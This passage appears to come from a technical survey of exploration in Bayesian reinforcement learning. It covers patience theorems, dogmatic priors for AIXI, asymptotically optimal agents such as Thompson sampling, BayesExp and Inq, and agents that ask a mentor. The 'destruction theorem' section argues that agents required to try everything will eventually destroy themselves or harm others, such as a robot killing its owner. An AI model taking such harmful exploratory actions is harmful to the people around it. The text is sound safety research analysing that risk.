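| 0 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.04 | 0.238 | 0.02 | 12 |
| 0.06 | 0.242 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.07 | 0.244 | 0.005 | 49 |
| 0.08 | 0.246 | 0 | never |

If q is 0.08 or more, no horizon is long enough to justify a try. Patience favours exploration when a bad trial causes a single loss and a good one brings gains forever. A trap causes losses forever, so a more patient agent has more to lose from it as well as more to gain from the good case.

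An orthodox Bayesian would say that the agent is right to refuse a trial with an 8% chance of ruin and only a 10% chance of success, and by the agent's own probabilities it is. But if the agent's estimate of q is too high, refusing will leave the estimate uncorrected, and a longer horizon won't help.

### Patient agents in a world without traps

Fudenberg and He (2026) prove the strongest result in favour of the orthodox view in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*. Their agent is like a commuter who picks a route to work every day. Each road has a finite set of possible delays, whose probabilities she doesn't know. After a trip she knows the delay on every road she used, which also tells her something about other routes that share those roads. In the general model there are finitely many actions, and each one draws outcomes from one or more "sources" with fixed, unknown probabilities.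 A bandit is the special case in which each arm has its own source.

The theorem requires the agent's prior density to stay between two positive multiples of the joint density of independent Dirichlet distributions. These are standard priors for the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes. For a source with two outcomes, the uniform distribution is one example. Beliefs about different sources may be correlated, within limits, but the prior can't assign positive probability to any single world or too little probability to any region of possible worlds.

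Let θ be the true probabilities. Fudenberg and He measure the regret of a policy π by the discounted average of its losses,

R(θ, π) = (1 − γ) · E[loss₀ + γ · loss₁ + γ² · loss₂ + …],

where each loss is the mean payoff of the best action minus that of the action the agent took. Theorem 1 states that as γ approaches 1, the largest regret of any Bayes-optimal policy in any possible world goes to zero.

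Economists already knew that the average of this regret over the prior goes to zero in ordinary bandits. But that average can be small even when regret is large in worlds the agent thinks unlikely. The worst case matters especially when the agents' own patience affects which world they are in. Fudenberg and He give an example with two routes. Route B always has a delay of 1/2. Route A has a delay of 1 with probability equal to the share of commuters who take it, and otherwise has no delay. New commuters all expect this probability to be about 3/4. If their discount factor is below 1/3, none of them ever tries route A, so it stays empty and has no delay, and nobody finds out. If their discount factor is above about 0.995, every newcomer starts by trying A. As their patience increases further, the share of traffic on A approaches one half, where the two routes are equally fast.

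The proof begins with a simple policy that tries every action m times and then sticks to the one with the highest average. The trials lose at most a constant times m. The average of m payoffs is typically wrong by about 1/√m, so the policy loses about that much in each later round. If the agent's horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), the total loss is on the order of m + H/√m, and setting m to H^(2/3) makes both terms H^(2/3). For a horizon of 1,000 rounds, that means 100 trials of each action and a total loss on the order of 100, or a tenth of a unit per round. For a million rounds, the loss is on the order of a hundredth of a unit per round. The optimal policy must do at least as well as this simple one by the agent's own beliefs.

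This limits only the regret that the agent expects, averaged over the worlds it considers possible. The condition on the prior turns this average into a result about the true world by ensuring that, with high probability, the agent's posterior always gives at least some fixed probability to worlds close to the true one. If the agent often took bad actions in the true world, those actions would also be bad in the nearby worlds, and its expected regret would be too large. To complete the argument, Fudenberg and He divide time into short blocks and show that what the agent expects to see within a block can't differ too much from what it is actually likely to see.

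The first step of this proof fails if some action is a trap, meaning that its harm can't be undone. The simple policy tries everything, and it loses little overall only because one bad trial lowers utility by at most a fixed amount. In Fudenberg and He's model, every action is available in every period and no action changes the odds of any source, so the agent can always go back to its old choice. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that might destroy something by trying an action, and the amount of exploration matters most in such cases.

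The regret still vanishes for someone who averages the losses over a different horizon, as long as that horizon is at least a fixed fraction of the agent's own. Someone with a much shorter horizon may see mostly the losses from the trials. In one of Fudenberg and He's examples, a seller offers a worthless product to a buyer who doesn't know its quality. The more patient the buyer is, the more times she buys it before giving up. A seller with a short enough horizon can make more money from her than from a buyer who knows the quality of every product.

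### Optimal agents that stop learning

The theorem is about a limit, but every real agent has a fixed discount factor. The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that an optimal agent with a fixed discount factor can, in Fudenberg and He's words, "settle on an inferior arm with positive probability".

An example shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and that another gives 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent considers every value of that probability equally likely, which satisfies Fudenberg and He's condition. Its discount factor is 0.9, and its first two pulls of the unknown arm both give 0. It now expects the arm to give 0.25 on average, so another pull would give up 0.25 in expected reward. Even if that pull revealed the arm's exact mean, the information would be worth only about 0.016 per later round, or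 at most 0.14 in total, because the later rounds have a total weight of 9. The agent therefore switches permanently to the known arm and learns nothing more about the other. If the unknown arm's true mean is 0.8, the agent abandons the better arm in this way with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The same calculation for more patient agents gives these results.

| Discount factor | Total weight of later rounds | Failures at the start that make the agent quit | Probability of this if the true mean is 0.8 |
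|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4 | 0.0016 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 7 | 0.00001 |

The agent can also go wrong in other ways, so these probabilities are lower bounds on its chance of settling on the worse arm. They shrink quickly as the agent becomes more patient, but none is zero.

*On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) gives a more general reason why learning stops. It measures experimentation in a round by how much expected payoff the agent gives up in that round, compared with the action that looks best at the time. Over an optimal agent's whole life, the expected total is at most

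(γ/(1 − γ)) × (expected payoff with full information − expected payoff with none),

where both payoffs are per round. To see why, let W be the average discounted payoff that the agent expects from now on. The agent could always repeat the action that looks best, so W is at least that action's expected payoff. An optimal agent gives up payoff now only if it expects W to rise by enough to make up for it. But W can rise only from what the agent can expect with no information to what it could expect with full information.

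In the example with the untried action, these two figures are 0.5 and 0.54, so the bound is 0.04 · γ/(1 − γ). The agent gave up 0.23 on the single trial, and comparing this with the bound gives the same condition as before. For every discount factor, there are problems in which an optimal agent experiments almost as much as the bound allows. But because the bound is finite for any γ below 1, the amount the agent sacrifices for information must eventually shrink to nothing, and from then on it acts much like a greedy agent.

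Later work extended Rothschild's result to bandits with more arms and other kinds of payoffs, but the result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a myth that the Gittins index rule leads to incomplete learning in general, because Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule learns completely.

When an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, incomplete learning may be practically certain. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that chooses a number x and observes y = α + βx plus random noise, without knowing the intercept α or the slope β. In one example, x is a firm's advertising decision, y is its sales, and its profit is y − x²/2, so the most profitable x is β.

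Suppose that α and β are both 1, but the firm believes that they are 1.25 and 0.5. It then thinks the best x is 0.5 and expects average sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. True average sales at that x are also 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The firm's two errors cancel out, so its average sales match what it believes. It earns 1.375 per round, but would earn 1.5 at the x that is actually best.

A firm could separate the slope from the intercept by varying x, and a forward-looking firm does vary it somewhat. But as its beliefs settle, it changes x less and less, and the total variation is too small to reveal the slope. Kaji and colleagues prove that in this example, for every discount factor below 1, an optimal firm assigns probability 1 to its estimate of the slope converging to a wrong value. The firm can work this out before it starts and still have no reason to change its policy. The theorem assumes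 that the noise and the prior are normally distributed, and it holds even when the firm's model is correctly specified and the firm plans ahead.

The theorem does not establish how far the estimate will end up from the truth, so converging to a wrong value may not matter much. Kaji and colleagues also simulated the advertising example for 1,000 periods, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the firm started with a fairly confident estimate of 0.5, the median final estimate was 0.53, and when it started at 1.5, the median was 1.36. These quite impatient firms kept most of their original error. With infinite patience the conflict disappears, because a policy that learns the true slope and acts on it earns the highest possible long-run average.

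The orthodox Bayesian can accept all of this. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives little weight to what happens after a few dozen rounds, so it shouldn't sacrifice reward for information that it will use mainly after that. If its designers care about those later rounds, they should have given it a higher discount factor. That answer works well for Rothschild's agent, whose chance of error falls as the discount factor rises. But Fudenberg and He don't give a sharp rate at which regret falls, so a designer can't use their theorem to determine how much patience is enough.

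### A prior that patience can't correct

More patience doesn't always help, even when there are no traps. Fudenberg and He show this with a bandit in which arms A and B can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent gives probability 0.9 to a single world, called an atom, in which A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0. It spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all possible payoff probabilities for the two arms. In the true world, A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1.

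For every discount factor between 0 and 1, every optimal policy chooses A forever. The agent still values information, but it is waiting for better information, because any payoff from A other than 1/2 would rule out the pessimistic world. Waiting for such a payoff before trying B avoids a loss of half a unit in the pessimistic world, a gain of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in expectation. In the other worlds, the wait lasts two rounds on average and loses at most one unit per round, so the expected loss is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Discounting scales both bounds equally, so waiting is better at any discount factor.

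In the true world, the payoff the agent is waiting for never comes. Each payoff of 1/2 makes it more confident that it is in the pessimistic world. It assigns that world a probability of 0.9 at first, 0.964 after one pull and 0.998 after ten. The agent loses half a unit in every round.

The problem also affects worlds near the true one. This matters because the agent gives the true world itself zero probability, although it gives positive probability to every region around it. If A pays something other than 1/2 once in a million rounds, the agent will wait about a million rounds before it considers B. For any given discount factor, there is a region of such worlds, with positive prior probability, where the wait is longer than the agent's horizon and its regret is roughly 1/4 or more.

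Fudenberg and He's condition rules this prior out. They don't claim that the condition is the weakest possible, and they leave open whether patience is enough in an ordinary bandit for every correlated prior that has a density and gives every region positive probability. The condition also excludes some priors that people take seriously, such as AIXI's, which consists entirely of atoms because it gives positive probability to each environment on an infinite list. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, even in a world without traps.

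### How a dogmatic prior works

The main objection to the orthodox view is that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy by leading it to expect a bad outcome if it stops. Leike gives a particularly clear construction of such a prior.

Choose any deterministic policy π that a computer could follow, and let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of all the environments in its class. For each environment ν, define a twin that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Let ρ be the mixture of these twins, with the same weights that ξ gives to the originals. The dogmatic prior is

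ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ,

where ε is a small positive number. Each twin is itself in the class, because a program for ν can be combined with a check on whether the agent has followed π. The new prior also gives every environment at least ε times its old weight. It therefore excludes nothing that the ordinary prior included.

Suppose that the agent has followed π so far and has seen some history h. The ordinary environments and their twins gave h the same probability, so ρ(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ρ is

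(1 − ε) · ρ(h) / (ε · ξ(h) + (1 − ε) · ρ(h)) = 1 − ε,

which was also its prior weight. The agent can still learn a great deal about its environment in other respects, since evidence shifts the weights within ξ and ρ.

Let ε be 0.1. Suppose the agent's ordinary expected value is 0.2 for obedience and 0.95 for the best alternative, where 1 means getting the highest possible reward in every round.

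| | Value under ξ (weight 0.1) | Value under ρ (weight 0.9) | Value under the dogmatic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow π | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Depart from π | 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 |

The agent follows π, and it will make the same calculation after a million steps if its ordinary expectations haven't changed. It will leave π only if the value of following it falls to about 0.1. The values are averages over the agent's whole discounted future, so this threshold is the same for patient and impatient agents. Yet if the agent left π once and then received any reward above 0, that reward would refute all the twins at once.

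Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. Its average reward is 1/3, well above 0.1, so the agent will stick to π, even though guessing at random would get about half the bits right. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected payoff.

Leike also proves that if the agent cares only about a finite number of steps, then for any deterministic policy there is a prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones. We can therefore predict almost nothing about how a Bayes-optimal agent will behave without knowing something about its prior.

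### Whether the prior is to blame

It is hard to find a general rule that excludes such a prior, even if nobody would use it. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect a programming language. Requiring that this language be easy to translate into some standard language and back would not always exclude dogmatic priors. In Leike and Hutter's original construction with ε = 0.1, the dogmatic language can imitate the standard one with only four extra bits of program. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, which is also short if π is a simple policy, such as doing nothing. This rule also requires someone to pick the standard language. Leike and Hutter mention Markus Müller's attempt to define a natural set of weights from how easily the machines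 can simulate each other, but no stable set of weights exists.

The choice of universal language matters less for prediction, because a forecaster who uses a different one makes at most a fixed number of additional errors. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that chooses its own evidence has no such guarantee. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That would help more with actions whose results appear in the data than with actions nobody has tried.

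The reply also doesn't address milder priors that have the same effect as the dogmatic prior, which is an extreme case of the same caution. A probability of only 0.08 for the trap, together with 0.1 for the good case, was enough to make the agent that might face a trap avoid the new action forever. That belief isn't bizarre, since many sensible people believe something similar about unfamiliar drugs or mushrooms, and they are often right.

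A second reply is that optimality was always relative to a prior. Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that AIXI gets the highest expected reward under its prior, not the highest reward in every environment. No result about a different prior can contradict that. Leike and Hutter draw nearly the same conclusion when they call AIXI a "relative theory". They add that if one measures an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under one prior, an AIXI with a suitably chosen different prior can get almost the lowest possible score.

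This reply defends the agent against the charge of irrationality, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to build or rely on the agent. Suppose an engineer has good evidence that the probability of a trap is 0.01, while the agent's prior puts it at 0.09. Over 100 later rounds, the engineer expects a trial to gain 100 × 0.035 − 0.232, or about 3.3 units. The agent will refuse the trial, which is optimal given its prior. The engineer should correct the prior if she can. If she can't inspect it, the agent's Bayes-optimality gives her no assurance. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* makes a similar point about a much simpler problem, where other designs achieve more successes than the Bayes-optimal one in some scenarios.

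A more general result holds despite both replies, and it doesn't depend on a strange prior. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the agent will eventually decide that its current policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the reward it expects to lose. A Bayesian can reasonably say that this decision is right, and that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent that cares more about the near future than the distant one.

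Orthodox agents do reach that goal in some settings. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem of Hutter's about Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal if the agent can reach every state from every other and its horizon grows without limit as it ages. Like Fudenberg and He's theorem, this one assumes a very patient agent and a world where it can recover from its mistakes.

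Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate exploration component to get more exploration than this, such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. But the extra exploration is a mistake by the agent's own expected utility. Kaji and colleagues prove that in their regression model, outside some borderline cases, every policy with a positive probability of learning the true slope is suboptimal at every discount factor below 1. A designer who wants the agent to be sure of learning the true slope in that model must therefore have it explore more than would maximize its expected utility.

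## Exploring by rule, and the danger of trying everything

Some theorists accept that drawback and add an exploration rule to expected utility maximization, so that the agent's success does not depend on a lucky prior. The prior must still give the true environment some probability, but it can otherwise be badly wrong, because the agent will eventually gather the evidence to correct it.

Leike reached this view by elimination, looking for a standard of success that a policy can meet in every computable environment and that doesn't depend on a prior. Sublinear regret fails the first requirement because of Heaven or Hell, and expected utility fails the second. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever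 if the agent takes the policy's action where the two first disagree, and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only nontrivial objective standard left.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Let hₜ be the agent's history before step t. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from there in the true environment, and Vᵖ(hₜ) the value of the agent's own policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions of the standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class and with probability 1,

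V*(hₜ) − Vᵖ(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps goes to zero:

(1/t) · Σ [V*(hₖ) − Vᵖ(hₖ)] → 0, summed over k from 1 to t.

Suppose arm A of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and arm B with probability 1/3. An agent that pulls B only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can meet the weak standard, since B's share of the pulls goes to zero. It fails the strong standard because, with a discount factor of 0.9, its value each time it pulls B is at least 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03, below the best possible.

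Both formulas measure the gap from the agent's current situation, so once the agent is in a trap, they no longer count the loss from entering it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) acknowledge in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent could destroy itself on its first step and still count as asymptotically optimal.

### Exploration that never ends

Leike gives an example of why this standard requires endless exploration. An agent can stay where it is for a small steady reward, or walk down a path that may lead to a much larger one. The path might open at any step, and the agent can find out only by walking it to the end. If the agent stops checking, it will do badly in every world where the path opens later. So it must keep checking forever, and some checks must last for its whole effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight after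 discounting.

An agent with a fixed schedule of checks does badly whenever a useless check is due. Lattimore and Hutter use this kind of difficulty to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A policy that explores at random can avoid the problem if its probability of exploring falls to zero slowly enough that it still explores infinitely often. For example, if an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its expected number of explorations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

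That simple rule isn't enough in general environments. In a 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues point out that it can miss a regularity that appears more and more rarely. Suppose an unusual action pays off only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at these steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. On average, then, it explores at only one of these steps in its whole life, and with probability about 0.29 it explores at none of them. An agent that explores more often can still miss rarer regularities. If it explores with probability 1/log₂ t, for example, it can miss one that appears only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on.

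Long checks are even harder to produce this way. After step 100, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore on two successive steps only 0.01 times on average. Simple random exploration can be enough in Markov decision processes, where the same situations keep coming back. But a chatbot, an example from the 2019 paper, never returns to the same point in a conversation.

### Thompson sampling

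Thompson sampling explores by acting on hypotheses that may be false. The version that Leike and colleagues study repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 has a 10% chance of selection.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior on everything observed, and draw again.

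If the drawn environment is too optimistic, the agent gets less reward than predicted, and that environment loses weight. An environment that is too pessimistic may keep its weight while the agent acts on it, because the agent avoids the actions that would show it to be wrong. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws it and gets more reward than the pessimistic environment predicted. The agent explores less as these wrong environments lose weight.

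Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, and its horizon grows more slowly than time, its regret is sublinear. They also show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because an agent that starts a useless expedition continues even when it should turn back. They leave open whether it is weakly optimal, though the later papers by Cohen and colleagues call it weakly optimal.

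In the previous section's example of a possible trap, the known action gives a reward of 0.5. The untried action has a 10% chance of always giving 0.9, an 8% chance of being a trap, and an 82% chance of always giving 0.2. A Bayes-optimal agent never tries it, however patient the agent is. A Thompson sampler tries it as soon as it draws the good case. The chance of that stays at 10% per draw, because the sampler learns nothing new about the action until it tries it. After 22 draws, the probability that it has tried the action is about 90%, and in the long run it is certain to.

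Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward even when there are no traps. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of n other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. If the known arm gives 0.99, n is 100 and there are 100 rounds, always pulling the known arm loses 1 unit in total compared with always pulling the best arm. A Thompson sampler tries about half the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

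### BayesExp and Inq

The other two methods explore when the agent expects to learn a lot. They measure learning by information gain, which is how far the posterior moves:

IG = Σ w(ν | after) · ln [w(ν | after) / w(ν | before)], summed over all environments ν.

If an experiment would settle a question completely, its expected information gain is the entropy of the agent's current beliefs, −Σ p · ln p. The courier gives the gate a 0.3 chance of being open, so one trip by the shortcut has an expected gain of 0.61. If she put the chance at 0.01, the expected gain would be only 0.06.

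BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve within the effective horizon. If that gain exceeds a threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and recalculates. The threshold falls slowly to zero, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties.

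The agent explores less over time because there is only a finite amount to learn. Under its prior, the information it expects to gain over its whole life is at most the prior's entropy. If the entropy is 10, the agent can expect at most 100 separate phases of exploration with an expected gain of 0.1 each. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than time and the threshold falls slowly enough.

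Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the most informative plan for m steps. It takes the next action of an m-step expedition with probability

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq also considers expeditions that could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier, so that it has some chance of completing each one. It never commits to finishing an expedition, because an agent that was regularly stuck in long expeditions would keep losing value. When it isn't exploring, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

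Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its prior has finite entropy and its horizon doesn't keep growing. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a fixed level, Inq would complete that expedition repeatedly and learn an infinite amount, which is impossible. So the probability of exploring goes to zero. This can happen only if even the most informative expedition would teach Inq almost nothing, so Inq must be able to predict the results of any course of action over a fixed number of steps. Its Bayes-optimal action is then close to the best one, and it rarely does anything else.

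Inq is not computable, and neither is any other policy with this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of it in simulated grids with a single source of reward. In 20 × 20 grids, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampler often drew a world in which the reward was beyond its six-step planning horizon, and then moved at random.

Information gain does not depend on reward. With η = 1, the value used in those tests, Inq would try the possible trap on its first step with a probability of at least 0.5. The same bound would hold if the trap had a probability of 0.8 and the other two cases 0.1 each, because the experiment would be just as informative.

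### The destruction theorem

The 2020 paper shows that this danger comes from asymptotic optimality, not from a flaw in one of the three methods. Its main theorem applies to any event, such as a robot being wrecked.

An event E is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about. More exactly, a kind of situation that a computer program could recognize must occur infinitely often, and following some computable policy for k steps from there must cause E with a probability of at least ε each time, for some fixed k and ε > 0. For example, a robot might pass a staircase every day, where driving forward for five steps would wreck it with a probability of at least 0.001. If no combination of situation, policy, k and ε meets these conditions, E "becomes inaccessible".

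The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. In the true environment, with probability 1, the agent's value must not approach its maximum:

lim sup V(hₜ) < 1.

Here lim sup is the highest level that the value keeps returning to or approaching. The assumption allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. A robot that gets a reward of 1 on every second step and 0 otherwise has a value of about 0.5, so it satisfies the assumption.

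The key step is a lemma called "Try Everything". For any computable policy, any number of steps m, and any recognizable situation that occurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose that the robot drives at the stairs exactly nine times and never does so again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth attempt and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, because a program can simulate the true environment and count the attempts. Since the tenth attempt never comes, the robot sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. Each time it passes the stairs in the second environment, it could get a value of 1 by driving at them, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below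 a fixed level less than 1. The robot is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee for every computable environment. For a sequence of several actions, Cohen and colleagues repeat the argument one step at a time.

If E is accessible infinitely often, the agent makes infinitely many separate attempts at the policy that can cause it. The probability that E has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, this bound is about 0.37 after 1,000 attempts and 0.00005 after 10,000. The theorem follows. If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for every event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible.

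The version for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker. It applies to opportunities that arise on a positive fraction of all steps, and implies that E either happens or stops being accessible that often.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Now let E be the agent's own destruction. The theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point after which it has no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to do so. Cohen and colleagues note that even a pen gives a person this ability. An agent that has lost all such opportunities has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

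The result doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that a certain person, after reading the agent's history, would say it had been destroyed. E could also be harm to somebody else. The same argument shows that the robot will eventually kill its owner if it keeps having recognizable chances to do so.

The agent need not think any of these actions are likely to turn out well. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to find the answer to questions like this.

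Cohen and colleagues also ran Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq in 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a penalty of 30 units per step forever. All three explored until they fell into traps. The agents were approximations with a small class of hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, but it shows that the danger can arise in finite time.

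### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen. As Leike observes, asymptotic standards ignore any finite number of steps. A designer could have an agent act cautiously for a billion steps and only then switch to Inq, and it would still be asymptotically optimal. The theorem would give no reason to worry about the first billion steps, but asymptotic optimality would also be no reason to want the agent if those were the only steps anyone cared about.

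A more important limit is that the result applies only to guarantees that cover all computable environments. The proof depends on the strange environment in which the tenth drive at the stairs leads to endless reward. If the class contains no environment where driving at the stairs does any good, an agent can be asymptotically optimal in that class without ever driving at them. The designer must exclude environments where it does help completely, rather than give them a tiny prior probability, because the agent has to do well in every environment in the class, however improbable. The agent then has no guarantee if it turns out to be in one of the excluded environments.

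Narrowing the class of environments does not always make the agent safer. The agent becomes more cautious if its designer rules out rewards behind dangerous actions, but more reckless if its designer rules out the danger, as most of the literature does by excluding environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues note that agents with sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when there are any.

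Dropping the No Heaven assumption does less to avoid the danger of trying everything. If the true environment provided nearly maximal reward forever, an agent designed to recognize this could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even then.

An agent can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up asymptotic optimality, as Bayes-optimal agents do. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to its yielding 0 forever. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will always yield 0, and another trial would give it an expected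 value of at most 0.46, so it stops trying. If the second action begins to yield 1 at step 200, the agent will miss 0.5 of reward per step from then on.

Cohen and colleagues think such an agent behaves reasonably, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study universal Bayesian agents with this more modest kind of guarantee. Each agent's policy converges to a best response to its own beliefs, but its beliefs about actions it avoids may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which the agent only has to do as well in the long run as a mentor who explores on its behalf.

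## Asking a mentor instead of experimenting

Some facts are too dangerous to learn by trial, but somebody may already know them. A surgeon knows which cuts are fatal, so a surgical robot that can consult her doesn't need to find out for itself. In most formal models of this idea, when the agent asks for help, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent observes her choice but gets no explanation.

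The designer has to decide when the agent should ask. An agent that asks constantly saves the mentor no work, but one that asks too rarely may take a fatal action on its own.

### Kosoy's delegative agent

The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* starts with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The agent explores by a form of Thompson sampling, acting on one hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis still on its list implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state. If so, the agent lets the mentor choose. It drops a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold.

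Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes the best long-term action with probability greater than some ε. Any action the mentor sometimes takes must then be safe, which is why the check works.

In Heaven or Hell, suppose the agent draws World 1, where β is the right action. The mentor would never choose β in World 2, so the agent asks. She takes β, which rules out World 2. In general, when the agent asks, the hypothesis it has drawn predicts that the mentor will take the planned action with a probability above ε, while some rival predicts that she never will. If she takes it, the rival is ruled out. If ε is 0.05 and she has not taken it after 90 questions in that state, the drawn hypothesis has become at least 100 times less likely relative to the rival. The agent learns from either outcome, so it gradually stops needing to ask.

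The agent's horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy proves that the average regret per round is at most proportional to H^(−1/4) and that, with high probability, the number of questions is at most of order H^(1/4). If the horizon grows from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of ten, while the bound on the number of questions rises by only a factor of ten.

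This regret is relative to the best policy, so the agent can do much better than its mentor. In a bandit problem, even a mentor who picks arms at random satisfies Kosoy's assumption if ε is small enough, and the agent still learns which arm is best.

The bound is weak for realistic problems because it contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, so the bound would be uninformative for horizons below a million steps even if every other factor were 1. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions.

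The agent also has no protection against a mentor who makes fatal mistakes, because it considers only hypotheses in which she makes none. Once it has seen her take a dangerous action without harm, it may regard that action as safe.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of environments and a separate infinite list of mentor policies, as long as each list contains the true one. The agent ranks the environments by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It judges each plan by its lowest value across these environments.

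To decide whether to ask, the agent samples an environment and a mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates the value X that this policy would achieve in that environment. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan. It asks the mentor when X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or when Y is 0. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, and Y is 0.5, the agent asks with probability 0.2 when X is 0.9 and with probability 0.05 when X is 0.6.

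Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor from wherever it is, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. Neither result assumes that the mentor is competent. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that is simple enough for the environments on the agent's list to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by an action of its own choosing is at most

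(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number c compares this with the prior probability of a twin environment, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

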